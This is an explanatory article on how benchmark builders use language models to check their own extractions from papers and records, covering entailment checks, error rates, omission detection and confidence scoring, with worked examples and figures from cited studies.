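# Using language models to verify their own extractions when benchmarks are built

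## What does it mean for a model to verify its own extraction, and why do benchmark builders want it?

Researchers score AI systems against a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers. Many reference answers come from documents such as research papers, clinical notes or company filings. Extracting them by hand is slow, so some benchmark builders have a large language model do it, and then have a model compare each extracted item with its document. In self-verification, the same model does both jobs. People review the items that do poorly in the comparison, and the rest enter the benchmark without human review.

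In a 2023 paper on a technique called batch prompting, Cheng and colleagues reported GPT-4's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025), Park, Kang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read that paper and fill in a record with fields for the dataset (SVAMP), model (GPT-4), metric (accuracy), value (95.0), prompting method, and number of worked examples in the prompt (12). GPT-4o is the extractor here. In a second call, a model could then be given the paper and the completed record and asked whether the paper supports each field's value. This model is the verifier. If it passes every field except the number of examples, a person has to look up only that field instead of the whole record.

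### From document to benchmark

Extraction starts with a source, the document that holds the information, and a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may take. The extractor returns a record that fits the schema, but a value of the right type can still be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of an invoice dated 12 February 2024 for $1,530.00, for which the model's record has the date 2024-02-31 and the total 1530.50.

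Verification follows extraction. In the experiments in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier received the source, the schema and one candidate fact, but not the extractor's reasoning or stated confidence. It answered yes or no and gave a probability.

A probability of this kind can serve as a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the item is more likely to be correct. For the invoice, Goh and Mueller's method gave 0.99 to the vendor's name, 0.98 to the currency, 0.16 to the total and 0.03 to the date. The builder picks a threshold and sends items that score below it to a human reviewer. At a threshold of 0.5, the vendor and the currency pass automatically, while the total and the date go to review. The released benchmark contains the items that passed and those that reviewers confirmed or corrected.

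*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind that writes documentation for existing benchmarks. A model drafts a description from the benchmark's repository and paper. Another model call splits the draft into statements small enough to check individually, and a search step fetches the passages relevant to each one. A scoring tool then rates each statement from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the passages support the statement, a score near 0 means they contradict it, and a score around 0.5 means they do neither. Low-scoring statements go back to a model for rewriting or on to a person. Some pipelines use two cut-offs. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) describes a system that deletes values with low scores, sends those with middling scores to a person, and often accepts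 those with high scores without further checks.

The model that verifies a record can be different from the one that extracted it. Goh and Mueller used one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score records from five extractors. This is same-model verification when GPT-4.1-mini scores its own records, same-family verification when it scores those from GPT-5, another OpenAI model, and cross-family verification when it scores those from Google's Gemini models.

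### What the check saves

Benchmark builders want models to verify their own extractions mostly because it saves time and money. Experts who filled in the fields by hand took an average of 7 minutes 50 seconds per table when Park and colleagues timed them. At that rate, the 2,694 tables in their collection would take about 350 hours. Their pipeline found the papers and extracted the records in one day for under $500. But if people must then check every record against its paper, much of the time saved is lost.

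Skipping the check is also unattractive, because it leaves errors in the benchmark. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a benchmark by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract ideas and results from conference papers. They considered parsing errors inevitable, so they hired 16 students to check the whole test set. They paid $5 per annotation, so one pass over the 1,585 examples that remained would cost about $7,900 before bonuses. In four later rounds, new annotators rechecked samples of 400 examples, and the share they found mislabeled fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. In *SA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing research papers, human reviewers rejected about 17% of the claims that agents had extracted from 30 papers and revised many more. That pipeline deliberately collects more claims than it needs and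 relies on reviewers to filter them, so 17% is not a typical error rate for extraction.

Accuracy per field can also overstate how well an extractor works, because a record is correct only if every field is correct. In Goh and Mueller's test on personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields correct but got every field correct in only 46% of documents. Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *MetaLead*, annotated the results of 43 machine-learning papers by hand and found the same pattern. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose names from a list, it scored about 93 out of 100 on result values alone and about 82 on test datasets alone, but about 49 on complete records. A verifier that looks up each value separately could pass an incorrect record, such as one that pairs a correct number with the wrong dataset.

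A wrong record matters because the benchmark uses it as the answer key. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, systems must pick which of two research ideas performed better. The most common extraction error was a wrong "win condition", such as treating higher perplexity as better, though perplexity measures prediction error and should be low. A mistake like that can flip the reference answer, so that systems lose points for picking the true winner and gain them for making the same mistake. Wrong labels do reach published benchmarks. Goh and Mueller found them in the popular extraction datasets they examined.

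### Support in the source is not truth

The verifier judges whether the source text entails the extracted statement, meaning that a reader who accepts the text must also accept the statement. The usual working definition is a little looser. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, one of a series of competitions for programs that detect entailment, takes its wording from Dagan and colleagues (2006), who say that a text T entails a statement H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true".

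Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), object that readers infer many things that a text does not support. Most people would infer from the sentence "All your base are belong to us" that the writer is not a native English speaker, but they would infer it from the grammar, not from anything the sentence asserts. Under the revised definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what the hypothesis asserts from what the text asserts. This matters for extraction because, even if most people skimming a results table would take the number in bold for the result of the paper's own method, a record that does the same is wrong if the caption contradicts it.

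The definition still allows for background knowledge. Under it, "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" because readers know that Paris is in France. So a verifier can legitimately use some facts that are not on the page, and the builder's instructions determine how many. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) wrote such instructions for human judges in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, has a two-stage procedure for deciding whether underlying sources support a model's statement.

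Whether a paper entails a record is a separate question from whether the record is true. If a paper misprints an accuracy of 95.0 as 59.0, a record with 59.0 is fully supported but false. A record can also be true without support. Of the 18,127 records of Park and colleagues, 9,081 have no entry for the number of worked examples, and their human checks indicated that the gaps came from the papers themselves. An extractor that filled these gaps with zeros might often be right, since a missing number probably means a default setting, but the zeros would still lack support and a verifier should flag them. Support is enough when a benchmark asks what accuracy a paper reports, but when it asks how accurate the model is, the builder is also trusting the paper.

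A statement can be true and supported by its source but still be a bad answer. Hofmann and colleagues imagine a source that lists English and Spanish as a benchmark's main languages and adds that some questions address Portuguese. A language field containing only "Portuguese" would pass their factuality check.

### The four outcomes of a check

Each check pairs an extraction that is correct or wrong with a verifier that accepts or flags it.

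| | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Extraction is correct** | Correct acceptance: a good item enters the benchmark unread | False rejection: a reviewer spends time on a good item |
| **Extraction is wrong** | False acceptance: a wrong item enters the benchmark unread | Correct flag: a reviewer can repair the item |

The false rejection rate is the share of correct extractions that the verifier flags. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong extractions that it passes. Coverage is the share of all items that the pipeline accepts without human review. A silent error is a wrong item among these accepted items.

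Suppose an extractor produces 1,000 records, of which 100 are wrong, and the verifier has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%. It accepts 810 of the 900 correct records and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. Coverage is 83%, reviewers read 170 records, and 20 silent errors remain, or 2.4% of the accepted records. In general, if *e* is the share of extractions that are wrong, then

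coverage = (1 − *e*) × (1 − false rejection rate) + *e* × false acceptance rate,

and the share of silent errors among accepted items is *e* × false acceptance rate, divided by coverage. The result depends heavily on *e*. The best extractor in the study by Lin and colleagues, which pulled facts about people, places and organisations from documents, was right on 53% of the facts they could check. With the same verifier and 470 wrong records in 1,000, 94 would slip through and about 16% of the accepted records would be wrong.

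A builder who raises the threshold gets fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. To compare verifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the verifier's probability alone reached 0.78 when GPT-4.1-mini checked extractions by Qwen3.5-27B, and 0.85 when Qwen checked GPT-4.1. So the wrong fact scored higher than the correct one in roughly 22% and 15% of such pairs. All of these figures depend on trusted human labels to identify which extractions are wrong, but Lin and colleagues warn that a fact the annotators missed can look like an extraction error.

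When a verifier wrongly rejects an item, a reviewer can confirm it in a few minutes. A false acceptance is more serious because it puts an error in the answer key, and no later step in the pipeline is set up to find it. Too many false rejections are still a problem, since a verifier that flags everything saves no labour. If the pipeline deletes flagged items without review, false rejections also remove correct items. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of deletion on medication lists in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*. The share of listed items that were correct rose from 92.9% to 94.9%, while the share of true items that were listed fell from 92.8% to 91.6%.

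### Is checking easier than producing?

Gero and colleagues define self-verification as calling the same model several times to check its output and link each element to evidence in the text. They argue that verifying is often much easier than generating. In their example, a model lists the diagnoses in a clinical note, and a later call adds liver fibrosis. Another call then quotes the passage behind each diagnosis. The passage quoted for liver fibrosis shows that the doctors had ruled it out, so the last call removes it. The whole procedure raised F1, a combined measure of correctness and completeness, by 0.056 on average across three models and several clinical tasks.

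Part of the reason may be that verification is a narrower task than extraction. The extractor must search a long document for many fields at once, whereas the verifier is given a candidate answer and can reply with one word. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call the difference the generation-verification gap and separate three kinds. Computational gaps concern problems such as puzzles, where a solution may be far easier to check than to find. Aesthetic gaps concern quality that a judge can recognise but not produce. Factual gaps concern recall, as when someone recognises a name on a list after failing to remember it.

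They measured the factual gap with questions such as the final scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, which is a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 12%. For someone holding one right and one wrong score, the model would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. (In the remainder it accepts both or neither.)

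I̶t is not obvious how far this carries over to extraction.

 

The model was answering from memory, whereas a verifier has the document in front of it. The experimenters also supplied the wrong scores. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". An extractor's own mistakes are likely to be hard to reject, like "London", because they are the values it found most plausible when it read the page.

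The main worry about self-verification is that the model will repeat its own mistakes. If it took the wrong column of a table for the accuracy column, a second call to the same model reads the same table with the same weakness and may accept the wrong number. Error correlation measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same items, with zero for independent errors. Even models from different companies can have correlated errors. On stock-market closing prices, where GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each exceeded 90% accuracy, Davidson and colleagues found that their remaining failures coincided at more than twice the chance rate. A model presumably shares more mistakes with itself than with a competitor, although asking a narrower question and requiring a quotation could still keep the second call from repeating them. In the worst case, the second call repeats every misreading, so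 the false acceptance rate is 100% and all 100 wrong records in the example of 1,000 enter the benchmark with a passing score.

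## How does a verifier decide whether the source supports an extracted value?

A second model call is more likely to repeat the extractor's mistake if it has to judge a whole record against a whole paper, because it must then reread everything much as the extractor did. Many pipelines therefore split the check into smaller steps. They turn each extracted value into a full statement, find the passage that bears on it, and ask the model whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. They search separately for anything the extractor left out, since a missing value produces no statement to check.

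### Four calls to one model

The 2023 pipeline of Gero and colleagues, which struck liver fibrosis from the list of diagnoses, is an early version of this procedure. It makes four calls to the same model: extract a list, add omissions, quote evidence for each item, and prune the items that the quotations do not support. (For long notes they repeated the omission call at least five times, until it turned up nothing new.)

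The method was tested with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: naming the treatment groups in 100 abstracts of clinical trials, listing the medications in 105 snippets of clinical notes and saying whether each was still in use, and assigning diagnosis and procedure codes to 500 hospital records. The gains varied a lot. GPT-4's F1 on treatment groups rose from 0.419 to 0.530, but GPT-3.5's on one set of codes rose only from 0.431 to 0.435. A single prompt with all the instructions did slightly worse than plain extraction, so splitting the work into separate calls seems to matter.

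The omission call adds items to the list, and the prune call removes them. When GPT-3.5 listed medication names, the omission call alone raised the share of true items found from 92.8% to 94.6% but lowered the share of listed items that were correct from 92.9% to 88.1%. Of 1,000 extracted names, about 71 would be wrong, and the published averages imply that the prune call alone removed only roughly 22 of those, along with 12 correct names. Its false rejection rate was therefore about 1%, and its false acceptance rate was about 70%.

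Most of the quotations came from the right part of the text. In the trial abstracts, 93% of GPT-4's quotations overlapped with a passage that human annotators had marked, even though the annotators marked less than 4% of the text. But a quotation from the right place can still fail to support the extracted item, and much of the later work deals with that problem.

### Turning a field into a statement

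The verifier needs a statement that can be true or false, such as "GPT-4 reached an accuracy of 95.0 on SVAMP with 12 worked examples in the prompt", rather than a bare value such as 95.0. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (2025) credits an early version of this idea to Hou and colleagues (2019), who treated each combination of task, dataset, metric and score as a hypothesis that the source paper's text either entails or does not. For simple fields, the statement can be just the field's name and value, such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17" in *SafePassage* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline for legal documents.

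The statement also has to make sense on its own. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 tests of support checking and discarded about 42% of them because a model labelled the statement ambiguous or unverifiable by itself. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

Long sentences should be split before they are checked, because the source may support only part of a sentence. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) split peer reviewers' comments into single claims before checking each against the manuscript, partly because reviewers mix facts with opinions in one sentence. Benchmark records, however, can be split too far. Timmer and colleagues found that models can extract each value correctly and still combine them wrongly, so each statement being checked should keep the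 value together with its model, dataset and metric.

### Finding the passage

The verifier can search the document for relevant passages, or the extractor can supply a quotation with each value. *BatteryLake* (2026), which covers battery ageing data, formally requires the extractor either to support a value with a verbatim quotation that occurs in the source and entails the value, or to declare that the source does not state the value. Ordinary code can test whether the quotation occurs in the source, but deciding whether it entails the value takes judgement.

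Even checking whether a quotation occurs in the document is difficult, because models copy inexactly. Barrow and colleagues found that 5–10% of quotations from the best models they tried failed an exact match, and that Llama 4 Scout altered 42% of its quotations. The models silently corrected scanning errors and spelling, dropped or added words, and in one case translated an English word into French. SafePassage therefore uses an algorithm from molecular biology to find the most similar stretch of text in the document, and rejects the quotation if fewer than 60% of the aligned characters match. A quotation with a changed digit can pass this threshold, but the next step receives the document's own wording and can still detect the mismatch.

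The source text can also change if a publisher replaces the file or a new parser reads it differently. *Warranted Extraction* (Rosing, 2026) describes a system for medical insurance policies that ties every claim to a verbatim span in a fixed copy of the document. The copy has a digital fingerprint, so anyone can later confirm that the text is the same.

### What code can check without a model

Code can catch some errors without a language model. In the invoice example of Goh and Mueller, a calendar check rejects the date 2024-02-31, and a search of the invoice for 1530.50 finds no match. Code can also test whether a value has the type that the schema requires, whether the line items add up to the total, or whether the subgroup sizes add up to the sample size. In *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, code tests whether each quotation appears in the evidence and contains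 the number it is supposed to support. The system discards quotations that fail and abstains when the evidence it needs is missing. These checks need little computation, give the same result every time, and do not repeat the extractor's misreadings.

They cannot establish that a number means what the record claims. Suppose a paper compares two models, Alder and Birch, on a set of arithmetic problems:

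| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alder | 79.6 |
| Birch | 84.1 |

The extractor reads Birch's row instead of Alder's and records an accuracy of 84.1 for Alder. The value fits the schema because it is a number between 0 and 100, and a string search finds 84.1 in the paper. If the extractor quotes "Birch 84.1", the quotation is in the paper and the number is in the quotation. The record passes all of these checks even though it is wrong. FinVerify has the same limit. According to its documentation, a genuine quotation does not guarantee that the period, unit or entity attached to the number is right.

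An extracted value sometimes appears in the source but is recorded in the wrong field. *VERDICT* (2026) compared 235 numeric values with the chemistry articles they came from. Of these, 216 appeared verbatim, and another 15 appeared in the article but belonged in a different field. A search for the number alone would have passed those 15 too.

Code can also reject items that the source supports. Only half of the 653 prose snippets in the same database shared most of their wording with the article, so exact matching is a poor test for prose. Comparing numbers can also fail. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the paper's test, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. Rounding and changes of unit may explain some of these rejections. A failed number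 match is therefore a good reason to recheck an item but a weak reason to delete it.

### Does the passage support the statement?

In the Alder example, the entailment check should catch the error that the string search misses. Given the whole table and the statement "Alder reached an accuracy of 84.1", the verifier should answer that the table contradicts the statement, because Alder's row has 79.6. It can do this only if the passage includes the row labels. If the extractor quoted only "84.1", the correct answer is that the quotation doesn't show whose score it is.

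It helps to distinguish text that contradicts a value from text that doesn't address it. A contradicted value probably needs correcting, but if the text doesn't address the value, the search may just have fetched the wrong passage. Barrow and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which a model recorded a hearing as private and quoted the words "date(s) of hearing", which are in the document but have nothing to do with privacy. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues add a fourth label, "partially supported", for claims that are only partly right.

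A small fine-tuned model can judge support better than a large language model. Barrow and colleagues had people label 1,500 extractions from Canadian refugee decisions and tested how well several scorers flagged the unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 78% of them, and 88% of its flags were right. They also tested an encoder, a much smaller kind of model that returns a score and writes no text. An off-the-shelf version trained for entailment flagged only 21%. After they fine-tuned it on about 40,000 labels from the language-model scorer and then 500 from a person, it flagged 86%, and 93% of its flags were right. The 500 human labels took about two hours to produce, and each check with the encoder cost roughly one two-thousandth as much as a call to GPT-4.1.

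That result is encouraging for a builder with many documents of one type, but the encoder was trained and tested on the same few fields, so the result probably does not carry over to a new schema without new labels. Off-the-shelf entailment models also did badly in Peerify, with an average F1 below 0.24 out of 1 across the four labels.

#### Negation, speculation and direction

A verifier's prompt may also need to name the mistakes to look for. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues had models extract relations between genes, diseases and chemicals from 75 abstracts. A second prompt, the critic, then gave the model each relation with the original text and asked whether the text explicitly supported it. The prompt told the model to consider negation ("does not"), speculation ("might") and whether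 the relation ran in the right direction. The pipeline kept only relations that the critic marked as correct.

In one case, the text advised against metformin for certain patients, the extractor recorded that metformin treats patients, and the critic rejected the record as negated. Models also misread conditional and hedged sentences. They often extracted a definite association from "Drug A may potentially interact with Drug B", and the critic marked these extractions as speculative. The critic also made mistakes, sometimes failing to connect a verb to its subject when a long aside separated them.

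With Llama-3.2 and no worked example in the prompt, the critic cut false relations by 58.5%, from 1,089 to 452. Precision, the share of kept relations that were correct, was still only 7.9%, and the share of true relations found fell from 9.0% to 6.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's precision rose from 33.1% to 74.1%, but the published figures imply that the critic removed about 27 of Claude's 47 correct relations along with 88 of its 95 false ones. A builder who deleted everything the critic rejected would therefore lose more than half of Claude's correct relations. Some relations counted as false were also right in substance but used a name that the dataset does not recognise.

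#### Answering before comparing

Another way to avoid the wrong-row error is to make the verifier work out its own answer first. In *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a system that extracts data from clinical trials, the verifier reads the cited page, answers the column's question, and only then compares its answer with the extracted value. It does this because a number on the page may answer a different question. In the Alder and Birch example, the verifier would look up Alder's accuracy, find 79.6 and notice the mismatch.

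The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values in the final table, but the table's accuracy was 91.7%. Blank and incomplete cells account for part of the gap, but the verifier probably also reproduced some wrong values. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, did both the extraction and the verification, so it may have been biased towards its own errors. Failure to reproduce a value was also an unreliable sign of error. When Ahuja and colleagues tried removing every value the verifier could not reproduce, 53% of the removed values were correct. A verifier can fail to find a value because the source does not contain it or because the verifier overlooked it, and it cannot distinguish the two cases. The released system keeps the values that the verifier cannot reproduce and sends them to a reviewer.

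### Finding what the extractor left out

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well models notice missing information. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single flaw, and had models score both notes against the transcript of the consultation. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, eight versions of the model judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not help the judges detect omissions well enough to be usable. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine and attributes it to the way language models direct attention to pieces of text, because an omission leaves no text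 to attend to.

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the open question with a series of closed ones. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each in the note. In a single call, this method detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes. A version with separate calls detected 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms, and named the missing fact each time. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the fact again under another heading.

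Structured records may be easier to check than clinical notes because the schema lists what to look for. For each blank field, the verifier can search the paper for the missing value. This is consistent with AbsenceBench, where models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. Missing records are harder to find because no blank marks where they should be. A builder could adapt the method of Fox and colleagues by having the model list every row of every results table and then check that each has a record.

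### How often is the verifier wrong when it objects?

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions on heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims, compared them with passages from four European guidelines, and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. Over three runs with four different search set-ups, GPT-4.1-mini labelled claims as refuted 606 times. The researchers checked each of these labels by hand, which few others have done.

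| What the audit found | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| The claim really contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Of the verifier's 606 objections, 47% were real contradictions. Many objections concern the same claim, and among the 160 distinct claims, 75 were verifier errors and 59 were real contradictions. The count of verifier errors is less certain, because a clinician confirmed only the contradictions. GPT-5.4, used as a second judge and given the same passages, also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had cleared, so either the auditors were too lenient or the two models made the same mistake.

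The verifier accepted 14,274 claims and mistakenly objected to 235, a false rejection rate of under 2%. Mistaken objections make up a large share of all its objections because few of the extracted claims were wrong, not because it was guessing. If the extractor had made more errors, a larger share of the same verifier's objections would have been justified.

The clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. At that rate, the verifier would have accepted about 450 wrong claims across all 14,274, compared with the 284 it caught. Because the sample was small, the number accepted could plausibly be anywhere from 95 to 963, which puts the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepted) between 25% and 77%. All five errors the clinician found were near misses, such as a heart-rate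 threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Masimov and colleagues think that a check comparing numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

Mistaken objections do more damage when a pipeline acts on them automatically. In the cardiology study, a model rewrote the refuted claims, and this rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers. A pipeline that deletes values instead can lose correct ones. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects results from papers and rejects those that seem incompatible with its definitions. On ten papers, the datasets it detected were all correct, but it found only 62.1% of those it should have, mainly because the compatibility check was too strict. The raw extraction had found 96.1%, though with some errors.

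### Results on general tests of support checking

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* combines 11 datasets of documents and claims, with human labels for whether each document supports its claim. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they flag. Guessing scores 50%. The best published system as of 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, report that their system scored 79.51% on the same 29,320 claims, a difference within the margin of error.

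Checkers with similar scores can make quite different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system, which combines three models, with each of those models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Specialised model A | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| Specialised model B | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| General frontier model | 20.3% | 20.5% |

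All four models have a balanced accuracy between 77% and 80%, but the general model looks preferable to the specialised ones for an answer key, where a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. The results depend heavily on the type of text. GauntletScore reached 91% on one dataset and 60% on another, and on news summaries it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims. Most of the datasets are prose, so they are at best a rough guide to how a checker would perform on tables of results.

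Some of the apparent errors are errors in the labels. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples, most of them from the same 11 datasets, and found 117 with the wrong label and 159 that were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100, and a small specialised checker fell from second place to fifth. Because they used other language models to find suspicious examples, they may have missed errors that all the models share.

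The ambiguous examples raise questions like those a benchmark builder has to answer anyway. If the document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000, a strict reader would reject the statement and a lenient one would accept it. Another example requires knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football team. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models that Seo and colleagues tested, perhaps because examples settle such cases better than a general instruction does. A builder can use worked examples to show the verifier how much rounding to allow and which names to treat as equivalent.

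## How is the verifier's judgement turned into a confidence score?

The verifier labels each extraction "supported" or "unsupported", but the builder also needs a confidence score so that reviewers know which items with the same label to read first. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from a number the model states, or from a combination of checks. Some of these methods separate correct extractions from wrong ones much better than others.

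### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. If an extracted value consists of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

average log-probability = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*.

The score is closer to zero when the model assigned higher probabilities to its words. Calculating it takes no second call to the model, because the extractor has already computed those probabilities.

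Averaging the log probabilities of a value's tokens stops long values from scoring low merely because they are long, but it can hide a single doubtful token. Suppose a value has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, perhaps a blurred digit, with 0.3. The average is 0.88 when converted back to a probability, which looks fairly safe. The sum, converted the same way, is 0.27, the probability of the whole value.

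*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested the average token probability on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices, about 27% of which were wrong. The average had an AUROC of 0.705. A classifier trained on more detailed measures of token probability, including the lowest value and the spread, reached 0.880, so the average seems to lose useful information.

Even detailed token probabilities can miss errors, because they measure how likely the model's next word is given its own reading of the source. Kumar points out that a model can copy a scanning error with high probability. In the earlier example of the models Alder and Birch, an extractor that chose Birch's row by mistake would probably also assign a high probability to the digits of 84.1.

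### The probability of "True"

A verifier's judgement can supply a probability too. The builder shows the model the source and the extracted value, asks whether the value is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This calculation ignores the remaining 0.2, which belongs to other words.

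This requires a second call, so it is worthwhile only if it beats the probabilities that the first call already provides. Phalod (2026) tested whether it does in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* Five small open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has hard science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model chose the answer option with the highest average log-probability per token. The same model then judged whether the chosen answer was true.

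Because the options were known in advance, Phalod could turn the first-pass log-probabilities into a confidence score by comparing the options with one another. If option *i* has log-probability *s*ᵢ, then

confidence in option *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ)),

where *k* is the number of options and *s* is either the average over the option's tokens or the sum. The table gives the AUROC of each score for two of the models.

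| Model and benchmark | First pass, average | First pass, sum | Second pass, "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, the second pass improved the confidence score from barely better than guessing to good. For the DeepSeek model, which was trained on a larger model's outputs, the second pass made the score worse on both benchmarks, and no better than guessing on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama, the smallest model, did even worse on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.363, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

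The column for the sum weakens the case for a second pass. On TruthfulQA the sum beat Qwen-7B's self-check without a further call. If at most 10% of the accepted answers may be wrong, the self-check let Qwen-7B accept 46% of its ARC-Challenge answers, against 33% for the sum and under 1% for the average. On TruthfulQA the self-check allowed only 0.3%, and the sum allowed 12%. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the sum sometimes picks a different answer from the average, and Phalod scored it on its own picks.)

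Changing only the opening sentence of the verification prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620 but hardly affected Qwen-7B.

Phalod suggests that a model may notice an error in its reasoning more easily than a fluent false statement, though the experiments do not test this explanation. If it is right, verification should be more reliable for extraction, where the verifier has the document and does not depend on its own beliefs. But most extraction fields have no short list of options, so the builder cannot compare a value with the alternatives as Phalod did, and a plain sum of log-probabilities would penalise long values. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a second call or the first-pass probabilities will work better, but they are a reason to compare the two on one's own labelled sample.

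### Stated confidence

Builders often cannot see token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic did not provide them for any Claude model and OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models while reasoning was switched on. Builders usually ask the model instead for a confidence score from 0 to 100, or for a phrase such as "mostly certain" that they convert to a number.

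Stated confidence has done poorly on extracted fields. On Kumar's invoices its AUROC was 0.692, slightly below that of the average log-probability, and a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted nearly every field, including the wrong ones. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the bank OCBC tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on three collections of invoices and advertising orders, and the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. They report that the stated values often bunched near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to rank the fields.

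In the study by Jin and colleagues, the extractor returned its confidence in the same call as the extracted value. A separate verifier may do better, as separate verifiers did in the study by Lin and colleagues, though on different documents.

Evidence from outside the model helped much more. Kumar trained a classifier on 1,072 labelled fields to combine token probabilities with the quality of the scan, the position of the value on the page, and whether two differently organised readings of the invoice agreed. The classifier's AUROC was 0.928. A version using only measures from the text-recognition software reached 0.896, higher than the version using only token probabilities. Jin and colleagues combined legibility, page position, arithmetic checks and agreement with a second model, and reached between 0.91 and 0.997.

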